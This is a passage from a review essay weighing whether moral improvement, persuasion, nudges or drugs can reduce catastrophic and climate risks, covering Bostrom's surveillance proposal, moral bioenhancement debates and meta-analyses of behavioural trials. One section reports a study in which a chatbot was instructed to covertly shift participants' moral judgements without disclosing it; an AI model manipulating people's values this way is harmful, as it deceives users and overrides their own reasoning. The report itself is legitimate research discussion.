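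For weapons that anybody could make, Bostrom thinks a general solution would require "extremely effective preventive policing". He imagines everyone wearing a tag around the neck with cameras and microphones, while software watches for suspicious activity and alerts an officer. He estimates that this would take less than 1% of world output if the cost fell to about $140 per person a year. He thinks the solution would also require global governance, because a pandemic could start in a single country that refused to police its citizens, and because domestic police cannot stop governments from attacking each other.

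But the 8,000-to-80 calculation also counts against policing, since a police force that stopped 99% of attackers would still let 80 through. Police can at least see someone assembling a weapon, whereas nobody can see whether a person's character has improved. If moral improvement and policing each stopped 99% of attackers, and their failures were independent, the expected number of attackers would fall to 0.8. Their failures are unlikely to be independent, though, because the people whom moral improvement failed to reach would probably be the most determined to avoid the police.

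Bostrom himself describes much of what could go wrong. Despots could use the system to crush opposition, people who knew they were always being recorded might become timid and conventional, and a world government that adopted a bad ideology might never allow an alternative. He also thinks that after the loss of a few cities, the public would probably support locking up a hundred innocent people for every real plotter. With 8,000 plotters, that would be 800,000 innocent prisoners. He claims only that the benefits deserve more weight than they have had, not that they outweigh these dangers. A commenter on the online essay *Enlightenment values in a vulnerable world* complains that critics often misread him on this.

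The political scientists Hobson and Corry (2023), in *Existential security*, consider his proposal the most dramatic example so far of where uncritically embracing security thinking may lead. Ćirković, in *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, objects that the residual is not fixed. Totalitarian rule can turn people against humanity, so heavy surveillance might create some of the attackers it is supposed to catch. His main illustration is an astrophysicist in a Liu Cixin novel who invites aliens to invade after the Cultural Revolution destroys her family. The effect is therefore a hypothesis and has not been measured. Ćirković recommends deradicalisation, and mapping possible technologies to find the dangerous ones in advance.

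Bostrom also lists narrower measures that would not require watching everyone. A few closely monitored companies could make DNA to order, so that nobody else would need a DNA synthesis machine. Governments could speed up work on air filters and outbreak detection, and discourage work on cheaper ways to enrich uranium. He warns that these measures cover only some of the possible dangers. But they combine institutions with engineering, and none requires dangerous people to become good.

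### Billions who would rather not pay

Climate change seems to suit moral improvement better, because partial success would help. If people who produce half the emissions became much more willing to cut them, the problem would shrink even if everyone else refused.

Bostrom is doubtful here too. He imagines an action that saves a person some fraction of their income but devastates civilisation if half the world does it. He guesses that a saving of less than 1% might tempt half the population. If people became so much more altruistic that it took a saving of 2% to tempt half of them, the change would prevent disaster only when the saving was between 1% and 2%. This is the same difficulty as with the clean boiler.

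Other critics say the problem is mainly a failure of coordination. *Climate Change, Moral Bioenhancement and the Ultimate Mostropic* (Rueda, 2020) quotes Robert Sparrow, who argues that removing institutional rewards for selfish and short-term behaviour would do more than any biomedical programme. John Harris, a philosopher who otherwise favours human enhancement, calls it "gross self-indulgence" to tackle problems like this at the level of individual morality. Rueda gives the example of a driver who sincerely wants an electric car but lives in a city with nowhere to charge it.

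An example helps separate coordination from motive. Suppose cutting a tonne of emissions costs £100 and prevents £150 of damage spread across the world.

- A household acting alone gets almost none of the benefit. It will pay only if it values a stranger's pound at 67p or more of its own.
- Under a law that binds everyone, if the damage would otherwise fall evenly on the people who pay, each household gives up £100 and gains £150. Completely selfish voters would pass it.
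- If only £30 of the damage would fall on the voters, and the rest on foreigners and future people, they will pass the same law only if they value a stranger's pound at 58p or more.
- If an invention then cuts the cost to £40, they need to value it at only 8p. Below £30 they need not care about strangers at all.

Sparrow and Harris are right that nobody's character has to change in the second case, which is a pure coordination failure. The third case is closer to what Persson and Savulescu describe, because coordination alone does not help when most of the beneficiaries cannot vote. But in this example, cheaper technology reduces the altruism voters need by a factor of seven, and no known method of moral improvement seems likely to increase their altruism that much.

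Persson and Savulescu reply that technology becomes cheap only if people accept taxes to develop it and then pay extra for it until the price falls. They give the example of clean cars. Few people bought them because they were expensive and had no fuelling stations, and neither problem was solved because few people bought them. Persson and Savulescu doubted that the Chinese government would support such cars until they became profitable. It did so with battery cars, and by 2024 nearly half of the new cars sold in China were electric or plug-in hybrids. The government achieved this through industrial policy that served China's interest in exports and cleaner cities, without any general improvement in morals.

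This example weakens the claim that moral improvement is necessary, but it does not refute the claim that it would help. Persson and Savulescu have always said that enhancement should make political action possible, not replace it. Bostrom similarly suggests in a footnote that if many people became slightly more benevolent, society might shift towards cooperation and support stronger institutions. This seems to be the most defensible version of the argument. A small moral improvement in voters could matter a great deal where a law is close to passing, but hardly at all elsewhere.

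### Who would take the pill?

Rueda tests the proposal by assuming the scientific problems are solved. He imagines a weekly pill that is safe, extremely cheap and certain to improve moral reasoning, feeling and motivation. He then asks how a government would get people to take it.

In 2008 Persson and Savulescu wrote that safe moral enhancement should be obligatory, "like education or fluoride in water", because the people who most needed it would be the least inclined to take it. Rueda expects refusals, civil disobedience and a huge system for checking that everyone took the pill. Harris points out that even the polio vaccine, which was sometimes given on a sugar lump, never reached everybody. Secretly adding the drug to the water supply would avoid refusals, but it would require the kind of unaccountable government that the proposal was meant to make unnecessary.

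If the pill were voluntary, the volunteers would probably be people who already worried about the climate. Rueda also cites a 2008 study by Riis, Simmons and Goodwin, who found that people were less willing to enhance traits they considered central to their identity, including empathy and motivation, than their mathematical or language ability.

Persson and Savulescu answer that much wrongdoing comes from weakness of will, so plenty of people might welcome help in doing what they already believe is right, as smokers do when they use medical treatment to quit. People also imitate each other, so a rise in altruism could spread beyond the volunteers. These replies have some force for climate change, where it is tolerable if some people don't take part. They have almost none for terrorism, because a would-be mass murderer does not suffer from weakness of will and will not volunteer.

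A more awkward objection, made by Stefan Schlag, is that the argument is self-defeating. If voters are too selfish to accept a carbon tax, why would they accept, and pay for, a programme to make themselves less selfish? Persson and Savulescu reply in *Biomedical moral enhancement* (2017) that people can sincerely commit in advance to a sacrifice they would refuse when the time came. For example, someone might agree today to a treatment that will make them generous next year.

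That is true of many people, but it isn't enough to support their conclusion. A parliament can exploit the same weakness by passing a carbon tax that starts in five years, which is simpler than inventing a drug. The treatment would have an advantage only if it were harder to reverse than the tax, and a weekly pill is easier to stop than a tax is to repeal. Genetic selection would be permanent, but the first children born through it would not vote for about two decades.

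A related difficulty is that the people who would have to develop moral enhancement and use it wisely need moral improvement themselves. Persson and Savulescu call this the "bootstrapping problem". They think wise use is the greater worry, since people have used so much other technology unwisely. Fenton, in *The perils of failing to enhance*, adds that the scientific progress they fear is also what could make moral enhancement possible. Savulescu and Persson accept this, so they do not propose to halt science. But if science continues, dangerous inventions may arrive before moral enhancement does.

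Harris's best-known objection, which borrows from Milton's *Paradise Lost*, is that doing right has no moral worth without the "freedom to fall". Persson and Savulescu reply that a naturally kind person who would never consider being cruel is no less free than a cruel one, and that they want only to make others as kind as the kindest people alive. They also use a thought experiment from the philosopher Harry Frankfurt, in which a device in your brain would force you to do right if you were about to choose wrong. You choose right for your own good reasons, so the device never operates. You seem to deserve full credit even though you could not have chosen wrong.

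This is a good reply to the claim that stronger moral motives destroy freedom, but it does not justify forcing a drug on an adult who refuses it. If many voters share Harris's intuition, the programme also becomes harder to carry out, even if the intuition is mistaken.

Nicholas Agar argues in *Moral Bioenhancement is Dangerous* (2015) that good moral judgement depends on a balance between several capacities, and that pushing some of them beyond the normal range while leaving others behind could make people act worse. Correcting a clear deficiency is safer, because there is already a normal balance to aim for. Persson and Savulescu themselves report an experiment that fits his concern. Volunteers who had inhaled the hormone oxytocin were more willing to sacrifice a person of another race than one of their own to save a group, while volunteers given a placebo showed no such difference.

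Their answer is to combine such treatments with reasoning that undermines prejudice, and to keep the strength of each motive in proportion to the reasons for it. That aim is sensible, but a drug that met it would have to be very precise. In *Moral neuroenhancement*, Earp, Douglas and Savulescu later concluded that basic capacities such as empathy were less promising targets than "second-order" ones, roughly the ability to adjust one's own moral responses to the situation. Savulescu's later work therefore moved some way towards Agar's position.

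### A change of worldview

Long before anyone proposed a pill, other writers argued that technology alone could not solve the problems it had created. They wanted people's beliefs or values to change.

The historian Lynn White made the most famous case for changing people's beliefs in *The Historical Roots of Our Ecologic Crisis* (1967). He blamed medieval Western Christianity for teaching that nature exists only to serve people, and for driving out the older belief that groves and streams had guardian spirits. He thought these attitudes had shaped modern science and technology, so he did not expect more of either to end the crisis. Because he saw its roots as largely religious, he argued that "the remedy must also be essentially religious". He asked people to stop believing that they are nature's masters, and proposed Francis of Assisi, who treated animals as fellow creatures, as a patron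 saint for ecologists.

Pope John Paul II named Francis the patron saint of ecology in 1979. Emissions kept rising, but giving a saint a title is a poor test of whether a religious transformation would work. The comparison of 186 societies that Varella and colleagues cite is more relevant, and it gives little support to White's remedy. White may still have been right about where Western attitudes to nature came from, but that does not mean reversing those attitudes would undo the damage.

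The philosopher Hans Jonas's view is closer to Persson and Savulescu's. In *The Imperative of Responsibility* (1979), he argued that modern technology had made traditional ethics inadequate, because it dealt with actions whose effects were nearby and short-lived. He proposed a new duty to act only in ways compatible with the continued existence of genuinely human life. Because nobody can predict the distant effects of a powerful technology, he thought decision-makers should give more weight to gloomy forecasts than to hopeful ones when the stakes are this high.

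Jonas therefore asked people to become more cautious and to extend their sense of duty to the distant future, though he did not require them to love distant strangers as they love their children. He directed much of this at governments, and he considered whether an autocracy might impose the necessary sacrifices more easily than a democracy. But too much caution can also do harm, since someone who always believed the worst forecast about a new technology might block a vaccine or a clean source of energy.

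Pope Francis asks people to change the most. In his encyclical *Laudato Si'* (2015), he criticises the "technocratic paradigm", a habit of seeing nature and other people as material to control and use. He welcomes much of what technology has achieved, but he thinks people who see the world this way tend to solve one problem by creating another. One of his examples of harmful consumption is the growing use of air-conditioning, which Weinberg had wanted to install in the slums. Francis calls for an "ecological conversion", in which people become content with less, feel grateful for the natural world, and connect how they treat it with how they treat the poor.

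Pope Francis wants political action as well as individual conversion. *Laudato Si'* states that the sum of individual good deeds is not enough, and calls for enforceable international agreements. In its 2023 follow-up, *Laudate Deum*, Francis wrote that the most effective solutions would come above all from major political decisions, though he also thought that no lasting change was possible without a change of culture. Conversion then has much the same purpose as moral enhancement does for Persson and Savulescu, which is to produce voters who will support the necessary laws and keep supporting them once those laws start to cost them money.

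## How far do persuasion and nudges change behaviour?

Nobody has run a trial of an ecological conversion, but researchers have run hundreds of field trials of more modest persuasion, such as energy-saving tips, letters comparing a household's electricity use with its neighbours', and recycling bins moved to a handier place. The largest collection of these trials is on household climate action, so it offers the best evidence on whether persuasion changes people's contribution to a problem by a few per cent or by tens of per cent. In the made-up comparison between a campaign and a risky invention, the campaign had to change that contribution by about 15% to match the invention.

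### How pooling can mislead

A meta-analysis averages the results of many trials. The trials measure different things (kilowatt-hours, car trips, hotel towels), so researchers first convert each result into an effect size, d, which is the difference between the treated and untreated groups, measured in standard deviations. By convention, a d of 0.2 is small. Researchers give larger trials more weight in the average because chance affects their results less.

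The average is reliable only if the published trials are representative of all the trials that were run. Suppose leaflets have no effect, and a hundred teams each test them on 50 treated and 50 untreated households. Chance alone will scatter the measured effect sizes by about 0.2 either side of zero, and a result has to reach about 0.4 to count as statistically significant. Two or three teams will get there in the hoped-for direction. If journals publish only those results, readers will think the leaflets work. With 5,000 households in each group, a chance result needs to reach only about 0.04 to be significant. Publication bias, the tendency of studies with positive results to be published more often, therefore produces a pattern in which smaller published trials report larger effects.

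The effects in small trials can also really be larger, because researchers can give each participant more attention. A team with 50 volunteers can visit each of them at home, while a power company with 100,000 customers sends a letter. Statisticians call larger effects in smaller trials a "small-study effect" whatever the cause, and much of the dispute over household trials is about the cause.

### Three million observations

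*Meta-analysis of randomised controlled trials testing behavioural interventions to promote household action* (Nisa, Bélanger and colleagues, 2019) pooled 144 estimates from trials published between 1976 and 2017, with about 3 million observations. It included only randomised trials that measured what people actually did in ordinary life, and it excluded payments and regulations. The average effect was d = −0.093. The minus sign means less of the harmful behaviour and can be ignored when comparing effect sizes.

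Nisa and colleagues translate this into a 6.6% "probability of benefit", but their figure is a distance in standard deviations that must still be converted into a probability. The conversion gives about a 53% chance that a randomly chosen treated household would do better than a randomly chosen untreated one, compared with 50% if the treatment did nothing.

Even that may overstate the effect. Trials with up to 100 people per group had an average effect of 0.335, but the 17 estimates with at least 500 per group, which contain over 99% of observations, averaged 0.028. Information was the most common treatment and one of the weakest, at 0.048. Nudges, which change the setting in which people choose, had a much larger average effect (0.352), but the nudge trials had only 795 participants in total. Recycling changed most (0.457), and driving hardly at all (0.036).

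Nisa and colleagues found no evidence that the effects lasted once a programme ended, but only 21 estimates included a follow-up. Their average was −0.13, with a confidence interval from −0.42 to 0.28, which is consistent with either a lasting benefit or a backlash. Nisa and colleagues also cite individual programmes whose effects did last. In one, households were still saving 1.3% of their water more than two years after a single message comparing their use with their neighbours'. In another, the savings from two years of energy comparisons shrank by 10–20% per year once the comparisons stopped. Most of the programmes in the analysis were brief, and half ran for a week or less.

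### Stern's objection

Stern (2020), in *A reexamination on how behavioral interventions can promote household action*, accepted the small average but thought it came from testing the wrong things. All but four of the trials dealt with things people do over and over, such as adjusting the heating or travelling to work. The most useful actions, such as insulating a house or buying an efficient car, need doing only once, so nobody has to keep up a habit. (Weinberg had made the same point about the IUD.)

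Stern also objected to testing persuasion on its own, arguing that it works best once other measures have removed the practical obstacles. Home-insulation programmes offering identical payments have differed tenfold in how many households responded, depending on how organisers ran them.

In *Reply to ‘A reexamination on how behavioral interventions can promote household action’*, Nisa, Bélanger and colleagues (2020) answered that a government should expect average results from its next programme, whereas Stern was picking out the best cases. They agreed that combining payment with persuasion might well work better, but said that most of the studies he relied on had not varied the two separately, so nobody could tell what the persuasion added. In the few trials that tried to influence one-off purchases of household appliances, the effect was only 0.036.

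Four studies of appliances are limited evidence. Khanna, Danilenko and colleagues (2026), in *Meta-analysis on comparative impact of behavioral, information, and monetary interventions*, later found 72, including quasi-experiments, and pooled the 53 studies of purchase decisions. The average effect was equivalent to a d of about 0.14, and energy labels did about as well as rebates and subsidies. This gives Stern some support. But over half of the results in the collection are based on what people said they would buy or reported having done. Studies of hypothetical choices found larger effects than studies of real purchases, by a margin nearly twice the average effect. The few studies of market shares found weak and mixed results. There were also signs of rebound, where people with a more efficient machine use it more and lose part of the saving.

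### Was the average really twice as large?

In *Alternative meta-analysis of behavioral interventions to promote action on climate change*, van der Linden and Goldberg (2020) accepted the trials but disputed how their results had been combined. They reanalysed the same data with several other standard methods and got averages of 0.19 to 0.22, about twice the original figure.

The difference comes from how much weight the large trials get. If persuasion had the same true effect everywhere, a trial with 5,000 households per group should get 100 times the weight of one with 50. But if the true effect varies between programmes, even a perfect measurement of one programme is a poor guide to the others. With a standard deviation of 0.2 between programmes, the larger trial should get only about twice the weight of the smaller one. Van der Linden and Goldberg argue that the method used in 2019 underestimates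 this variation when it is large, and so gives the largest trials too much weight.

They calculate that if 20% of people would do the right thing anyway, a programme with a d of 0.09 has to treat 38 people to change one more person's behaviour, and one with a d of 0.20 has to treat 16.

They may well be right about the variation. But their methods raise the average by giving more weight to small trials, which publication bias inflates most, and don't correct for that bias. Their estimate probably accounts for the variation better but is more inflated by publication bias.

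*Field interventions for climate change mitigation behaviors* (2023), a broader synthesis, combined ten meta-analyses covering 430 studies, some of which offered people money. Counting each study only once and adjusting for publication bias reduced the average effect from d = 0.31 to 0.18, or about 7 percentage points, which would raise the share of households that recycle from, say, 50% to 57%. In the 32 largest interventions, with more than 9,000 participants each, the gain was about 2 percentage points. The paper's explanation is that small programmes often work face to face with volunteers, while large ones tend to send reports to people who never asked for them.

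### The case for zero

Hardaker, Asanov and colleagues (2026) reanalysed the same 144 estimates in *No evidence that nonincentivized behavioral interventions effectively mitigate climate change*. They fitted many statistical models rather than choosing a single correction for bias. The models make different assumptions about how bias arises, and some include a real average effect while others don't. The method gives the most weight to the models that predicted the data best.

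They found an average effect of 0.000 and a 0.984 probability that the true average is exactly zero. The Bayes factor was 63.5, so the data are 63.5 times as probable if the average effect is zero as if it isn't. The 0.984 assumes even odds before seeing the data, which become 63.5 to 1 in favour of zero afterwards. Someone who began 90% sure that persuasion has some average effect should still end up about 88% sure that it has none.

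This test mainly compares an average effect of zero with fairly large effects, though. Before any data are included, the models with a real effect give only an 8% chance to one smaller than 0.1 in either direction. A true average of 0.01 would look almost exactly like zero, so the test would count it as evidence for zero. Hardaker and colleagues accept that real effects may be too small for the existing trials to detect. A trial needs about 40,100 observations to detect an effect of 0.028 reliably, and only eight of the 144 estimates have more than that. The true effects also seem to vary slightly between programmes, so some may do a little good.

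The more serious complication is that the analysis gave nearly all the weight to one kind of model, the precision-effect test. In effect, this model plots the trials from least to most precise, fits a line through them, and extends the line to an imaginary trial of infinite size. Here the line ends at an effect of about zero. The model treats the larger effects in small trials as distortion. If some of those trials did better because a researcher spoke in person with willing participants, the model removes a real effect.

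When Hardaker and colleagues removed this model and a similar one, leaving only models that correct for selective publication, the Bayes factor fell to 0.776. This means the data were slightly more probable with a real effect than without one. Starting from even odds, the probability that the effect is zero would be 44%.

František Bartoš, one of the statisticians on the paper, had been in a similar dispute about nudges of every kind, whose unadjusted average effect was 0.43. In Bayesian Spectacles' *Rejoinder*, he and his colleagues explain that people often mistake an undecided Bayes factor, which is an absence of evidence, for evidence of absence. The phrase "no evidence" in the title of the 2026 paper fits both of its results, but a Bayes factor of 63.5 is strong evidence that the average effect is zero or close to it, while a factor of 0.776 is almost no evidence either way.

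How much this matters depends on whom a programme is trying to persuade. Hardaker and colleagues repeated both analyses on parts of the data. In the table, a Bayes factor above 1 is evidence for an average effect of zero, and one below 1 is evidence for a real effect.

| Trials pooled | Bayes factor, all models | Bayes factor, small-study models removed |
|---|---|---|
| All 144 estimates | 63.5 | 0.776 |
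| People who did not volunteer | 27.4 | 20.5 |
| Volunteers | 2.73 | 0.227 |
| Information | 29.5 | 18.4 |
| Recycling | 4.53 | 0.036 |
| Nudges | 0.603 | 0.457 |

The evidence favours no effect by at least 18 to 1 for information, and for people who had not volunteered, whichever models are used. The choice of models matters mostly for volunteers. Recycling is an extreme case, with an average effect of 0.020 under the full set of models and 0.439 without those that adjust for small-study effects. The evidence on nudges is weak either way. Hardaker and colleagues ran 25 of these comparisons without correcting for multiple comparisons, so a few of the results are probably misleading.

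This makes the statistical dispute less important for planetary problems. Most of the people whose emissions matter will never volunteer for a programme, so a method that works only on volunteers will reach few of them, even if it does change the volunteers' behaviour. Transport is a partial exception to the estimates of zero effect. The transport data favour a real effect by about four to one, but its size is only 0.031. This is consistent with the result in Stuttgart, where drivers cut their trips by less than 1%.

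### From effect sizes to tonnes

Khanna, Danilenko and colleagues (2025), in *Behavioral, Information, and Monetary Interventions to Reduce Energy Consumption in Households*, pooled 192 studies covering 6.5 million households in 40 countries. The average effect was 0.22 standard deviations, or 0.13 after an adjustment for small-study bias, and they equate this with a cut in energy use of about 4–6%. Payments had the largest average effect. On the same rough scale, the 0.093 that Nisa and colleagues found for unpaid programmes would be a cut of a little under 3%, and the 0.028 from their largest trials a little under 1%. All of these cuts are well below 15%.

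An estimate based on 122 studies in 25 countries suggests that such programmes, again with payments included, could cut worldwide emissions by about 0.35 billion tonnes of CO2 a year. Global Carbon Budget's *Fossil CO2 emissions decrease in 2026* projects total emissions of 43.3 billion tonnes for the year, including 38.2 billion from fossil fuels. The cut would be about 0.8% of the total, or roughly three days' worth of emissions. Persuasion without payment would presumably achieve less.

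The estimate covers only how people use the equipment they already have at home, not travel, diet, or purchases such as a heat pump. A small saving can also be worthwhile if it is cheap enough to achieve, and a letter costs much less than a new boiler. Hardaker and colleagues warn that even unpaid programmes can be expensive to run, so somebody has to check the cost in each case.

### What the trials leave out

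Nearly all of this evidence concerns short, cheap attempts to change individuals without paying them, while their circumstances stay the same. A week-long trial cannot show what twenty years of upbringing would do. These trials also don't test the effects of changing norms, taxes or bans.

The household trials also leave out politics, but two very large experiments have begun to test persuasion aimed at it. *Addressing climate change with behavioral science* (2024) tried 11 interventions on 59,440 people in 63 countries. The best raised belief in climate change by 2.3% and support for climate policies by 2.6%, and one raised willingness to share information by 12.1%. None increased the effort people put into a task that got real trees planted, and several reduced it. Persuasion seems to have had less effect on outcomes that required more of the participants.

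Goldwert, Constantino and colleagues (2026), in *A megastudy of behavioral interventions*, tested 17 messages on 31,324 US residents and asked them to take actions such as joining a climate group or writing to their representative in Congress. The most reliable message told people that campaigns like theirs had succeeded before and that taking part would make them happier. It raised advocacy by up to 10 percentage points. Some of these outcomes were only promises, which are easy to make, but participants also wrote real letters, which the researchers delivered. The researchers did not measure whether any representative changed a vote. If some did, any resulting law would also bind people who had ignored the message, whereas a leaflet about thermostats affects only those who act on it.

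## Can character and moral values be changed deliberately?

The household trials were designed to change what people did, and mostly not what they cared about. Persson and Savulescu want the deeper change of getting ordinary voters to care more about strangers and the distant future. Most of those voters are already adults, so it matters how much adults normally change.

### How settled adults are

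People often answer the same survey question differently two years later, but this may not mean they have changed their minds. In *Measuring Stability and Change in Personal Culture Using Panel Data*, Kiley and Vaisey (2020) tried to work out how many had. They used the General Social Survey, which between 2006 and 2014 interviewed several samples of US adults three times each over four years. They tested 183 measures of attitudes and habits, on subjects such as abortion, free speech, trust and churchgoing.

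They compared two models. In one, people update, so each answer starts from the last and a change carries over into later answers. In the other, each person has a settled baseline. The news or a misread question may push one answer away from it, but the next answer tends to come back. If y₁, y₂ and y₃ are one person's three answers, the models make different predictions about the third:

updating: y₃ ≈ y₂

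settled: y₃ ≈ (y₁ + y₂) ÷ 2

Kiley and Vaisey then estimated how much weight to give the second answer when predicting the third. A weight of 1 would mean pure updating, and 0.5 would mean that the first and second answers predict the third equally well. For most questions, the estimate was between 0.5 and 0.6.

One question was whether a woman should be able to get a legal abortion after a rape. Of the 2,259 people who answered it three times, 257 switched sides between the first and second interviews. If every switch had been temporary, about half of the switchers (129) would have given their new answer again at the third interview, but 147 did. The extra 18 people are less than 1% of the sample, and this question showed more lasting change than most. About 40% of the questions showed no lasting change, and no more than 5% of people seemed to change for good on any question.

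Gay rights were an exception. Answers to all six questions on the subject showed lasting change, while President Obama and other leading politicians were publicly changing their positions. So it is possible but rare for adults to revise a moral view within a few years.

These figures are probably too low. Careless answers look like temporary changes, which makes people seem more settled than they are. The method also cannot detect a shift in which everyone moves equally in the same direction, and four years may be too short. *Change in personal culture over the life course* (2023), which draws on six long-running panels, points to growing evidence that attitudes change after major life transitions. Kiley and Vaisey suggest that having children may be one of these, but a campaign cannot easily bring that about. Even so, *Quantifying the Importance of Change for Understanding Differences in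 Personal Culture* describes low rates of lasting change in adulthood as the field's general conclusion.

### Waiting for a new generation

In a 1972 survey, more than 40% of US adults supported a law against interracial marriage. Three decades later, so few did that the survey dropped the question. A population's views can change this much even if most people never change their minds, because younger people with different views replace those who die.

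Suppose, to use invented figures, that 30% of the oldest adults and 70% of 18-year-olds approve of something, and that nobody ever changes their mind. If people live for about 60 years after turning 18, roughly one-sixtieth of adults die each year and 18-year-olds take their place. Approval then rises by 40 ÷ 60, or about 0.7 percentage points, a year, which adds up to about 13 points in 20 years and 40 points in 60 years. Kiley and Vaisey think that support for legal marijuana has recently grown mainly because younger people replaced older ones, whereas many individuals changed their minds about gay marriage.

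Generational replacement can change a society's values greatly, but it is slow. If every school began producing ideal citizens today, they would make up only about a third of adults by 2046. The time for influencing each person is also short. On some questions, including whether most people can be trusted, Kiley and Vaisey found lasting change among adults up to 30 and none among older ones.

### Therapy and chosen change

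People who get sustained help change more than survey respondents do. In *A systematic review of personality trait change through intervention* (2017), Brent Roberts and colleagues pooled 207 studies, mostly of people in therapy, and found an average change of d = 0.37 over 24 weeks. That is about four times the average effect Nisa and colleagues found for household climate programmes. The changes persisted in studies that followed people after treatment ended.

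Some of those studies only compared patients before and after therapy. People tend to seek help when they feel worst, so part of their improvement would have happened anyway, but Roberts and colleagues found the same result in experiments. A bigger problem for moral reformers is that patients mainly became more emotionally stable and, to a lesser extent, more outgoing. Becoming less anxious greatly benefits the patient, but it isn't the same as caring about people in Bangladesh. Patients with anxiety disorders changed most, and those in treatment for drug or alcohol use changed least.

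People who are not ill can also change their traits deliberately. *Volitional personality trait change* reports two 16-week randomised experiments in which people who wanted more of a trait tended to report more of it by the end, and their daily behaviour changed in the same direction. Training people to make specific plans of the form "if this happens, I will do that" helped them change, but the other method tested had no effect.

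In 2021 the psychologist Mirjam Stieger and her colleagues published a larger trial, in which 1,523 adults used a coaching app for three months. By the end, users' self-ratings had moved about half a standard deviation from their starting point in the direction they wanted, and the change was still there three months later. The trial had no control group for the full three months, because people on the waiting list got the app after a month. Friends and relatives also noticed the change, at least when the person had wanted more of a trait rather than less.

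Consent is not a problem here, because the participants chose how they wanted to change. But most chose to become less neurotic, more conscientious or more outgoing, all of which benefit the person who changes. Voluntary programmes improve the traits that volunteers choose, and few volunteers seem to want to become more self-sacrificing.

### Five minutes with a chatbot

In April 2026, Teng, Zhong and colleagues published a much quicker method in *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*. They asked 53 young people at the University of Hong Kong to rate the immorality of eight acts from 1 to 9. The acts included a judge taking on a friend's criminal case and a player passing the ball only to his close friends.

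After each rating, the participant spent five minutes talking to a chatbot. For four of the acts, the researchers had told the chatbot to lower any rating above 5 and raise any below 5, without ever revealing that it was doing so. It was to do this mainly by asking questions and suggesting comparisons. For the other four, it discussed neutral topics, such as whether cats are better than dogs. Participants rated the act again straight afterwards, and 47 of them did so again 14–16 days later.

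High ratings fell from 7.5 to 7.0 after the conversation and to 6.8 two weeks later. Low ratings rose from 3.2 to 4.4 and then to 4.7, though only 26 of the 47 participants had given any low ratings. The average hardly changed after the neutral conversations. Participants found the persuasive chatbot no more convincing than the neutral one, which Teng and colleagues take as a sign that participants had not noticed the persuasion.

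Teng and colleagues also write that the effect grew over the two weeks, which is doubtful. Extreme ratings tend to drift towards the middle of the scale when people rate again, and the chatbot always pushed towards the middle. The average for the neutral conversations would hide this drift, because high ratings moving down and low ones moving up would cancel out. The paper's supplement reports high and low ratings separately. In the neutral condition, neither group moved during the session, so the immediate effect looks real. Over the next two weeks, however, the high ratings in that condition fell more than those the chatbot had already lowered, which narrowed the gap between them. Some of the shift that remained at follow-up would therefore have happened without persuasion.

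"Moral values" also overstates what changed. The researchers had picked acts that people in a pilot study rated near the middle of the scale with only moderate confidence, so opinions about them had room to shift. They did not measure conduct. The closest measure was a rating of how much punishment the wrongdoer deserved, and the chatbot's overall effect on that rating was small at first and gone after two weeks.

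This method has a wider reach than the others because hundreds of millions of people already talk to chatbots every week. But the chatbot persuaded people both to excuse acts they had condemned and to condemn acts they had excused, so the result would depend on who wrote its instructions. The method might also stop working if a government told citizens that they were being persuaded this way.

### Drugs for trust and kindness

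Oxytocin, a hormone that influences social behaviour, was for years the most popular candidate for a moral drug. In 2005 a team led by the economist Ernst Fehr reported that men who had inhaled it gave more money to a stranger in a trust game, where the stranger could return a share or keep everything. According to *Oxytocin—a social peptide?*, six studies had failed to reproduce this result by 2015. *Failed Replication of Oxytocin Effects on Trust* (Lane, Mikolajczak and colleagues, 2015) reports two failed attempts to reproduce another result, in which oxytocin had made people more willing to leave an envelope of private information unsealed.

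Fehr then helped run a much larger test with 677 men, which found no general effect, as Declerck, Boone and colleagues explain in *What makes us trust another person?*. Kroll, Schruers and colleagues tested another 211 people and combined their data with part of that trial. They concluded that any effect is too small to interest most laboratories.

Fehr and his colleagues have since revived a narrower claim. University of Zurich's *Oxytocin Selectively Boosts Trust* describes an August 2026 trial in 359 men who had scored low on a questionnaire about trust. Those given oxytocin handed over about 15% more money than those given a placebo. The team had stated this hypothesis in advance, which makes the result more credible than most in the field, but Kroll and colleagues had found no sign that a person's usual level of trust made any difference. Trusting strangers is also different from treating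 them well. On generosity, Dolan (2026), in *Oxytocin has opposite effects on men’s generosity depending on their childhood experiences*, reports a study in which the hormone increased donations among people who had had harder childhoods.

In *Dissociable Effects of Serotonin and Dopamine on the Valuation of Harm* (2015), Crockett, Siegel and colleagues gave 89 healthy volunteers either a placebo or a single dose of citalopram, a common antidepressant that acts on serotonin. Each volunteer then chose 172 times between more money for themselves and fewer electric shocks for either themselves or an anonymous stranger. A computer carried out one of the choices at the end, so the decisions could have real consequences.

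From the choices, Crockett and colleagues worked out how much money a shock had to be worth before people would accept it:

| | Shock to self | Shock to a stranger |
|---|---|---|
| Placebo | 35p | 44p |
| Citalopram | 60p | 73p |

People on the placebo already demanded more money to hurt a stranger than to hurt themselves. Citalopram raised the price of hurting a stranger by about two-thirds, but raised the price of hurting oneself by just as much. It therefore seems to have made people more averse to pain in general without making them less selfish. In a second experiment with 86 volunteers, people who took levodopa, a drug for Parkinson's disease, did not demand more to hurt a stranger than to hurt themselves. They gave the stranger about ten more shocks over the session.

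A two-thirds increase after one pill is large for this field, but even with it, few people would buy clean boilers. Someone who would have paid £50 to spare strangers the smoke would now pay £83, and the clean boiler costs £500 extra.

The effect may not last, either. *Effect of acute citalopram on self-referential emotional processing and social cognition* (Hobbs, Murphy and colleagues, 2020) also found more helpful behaviour after a single dose, but proposals for a moral drug involve taking it repeatedly. In *Chronic escitalopram in healthy volunteers has specific effects on reinforcement sensitivity* (Langley, Armand and colleagues, 2023), 32 healthy people took a close relative of citalopram for three to five weeks, while 34 others took a placebo. The groups did not differ significantly on the social and emotional tests, which included a test of moral judgement and a bargaining game.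 The drug group responded less to rewards and reported more sexual side effects. The trial was small and did not repeat the shock experiment, so it cannot rule out a lasting change in how people value harm.

Psychedelics change people's feelings more than their decisions. *Catalyst for change* summarises a trial in which psilocybin, the active ingredient of magic mushrooms, increased emotional empathy but left moral decisions unchanged. *Psilocybin increases emotional empathy in patients with major depression* reports that one measure of empathy was 0.66 standard deviations higher than with a placebo after eight days and remained higher after two weeks, while two other measures showed no clear change.

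MDMA (ecstasy) has made some people more generous in experiments. *Modulation of Social Cognition via Hallucinogens and “Entactogens”* reviews one in which a high dose affected men but not women, and another in which people became more generous to friends but not to strangers. Generosity to strangers would help more with planetary problems, because most people already look after their friends.

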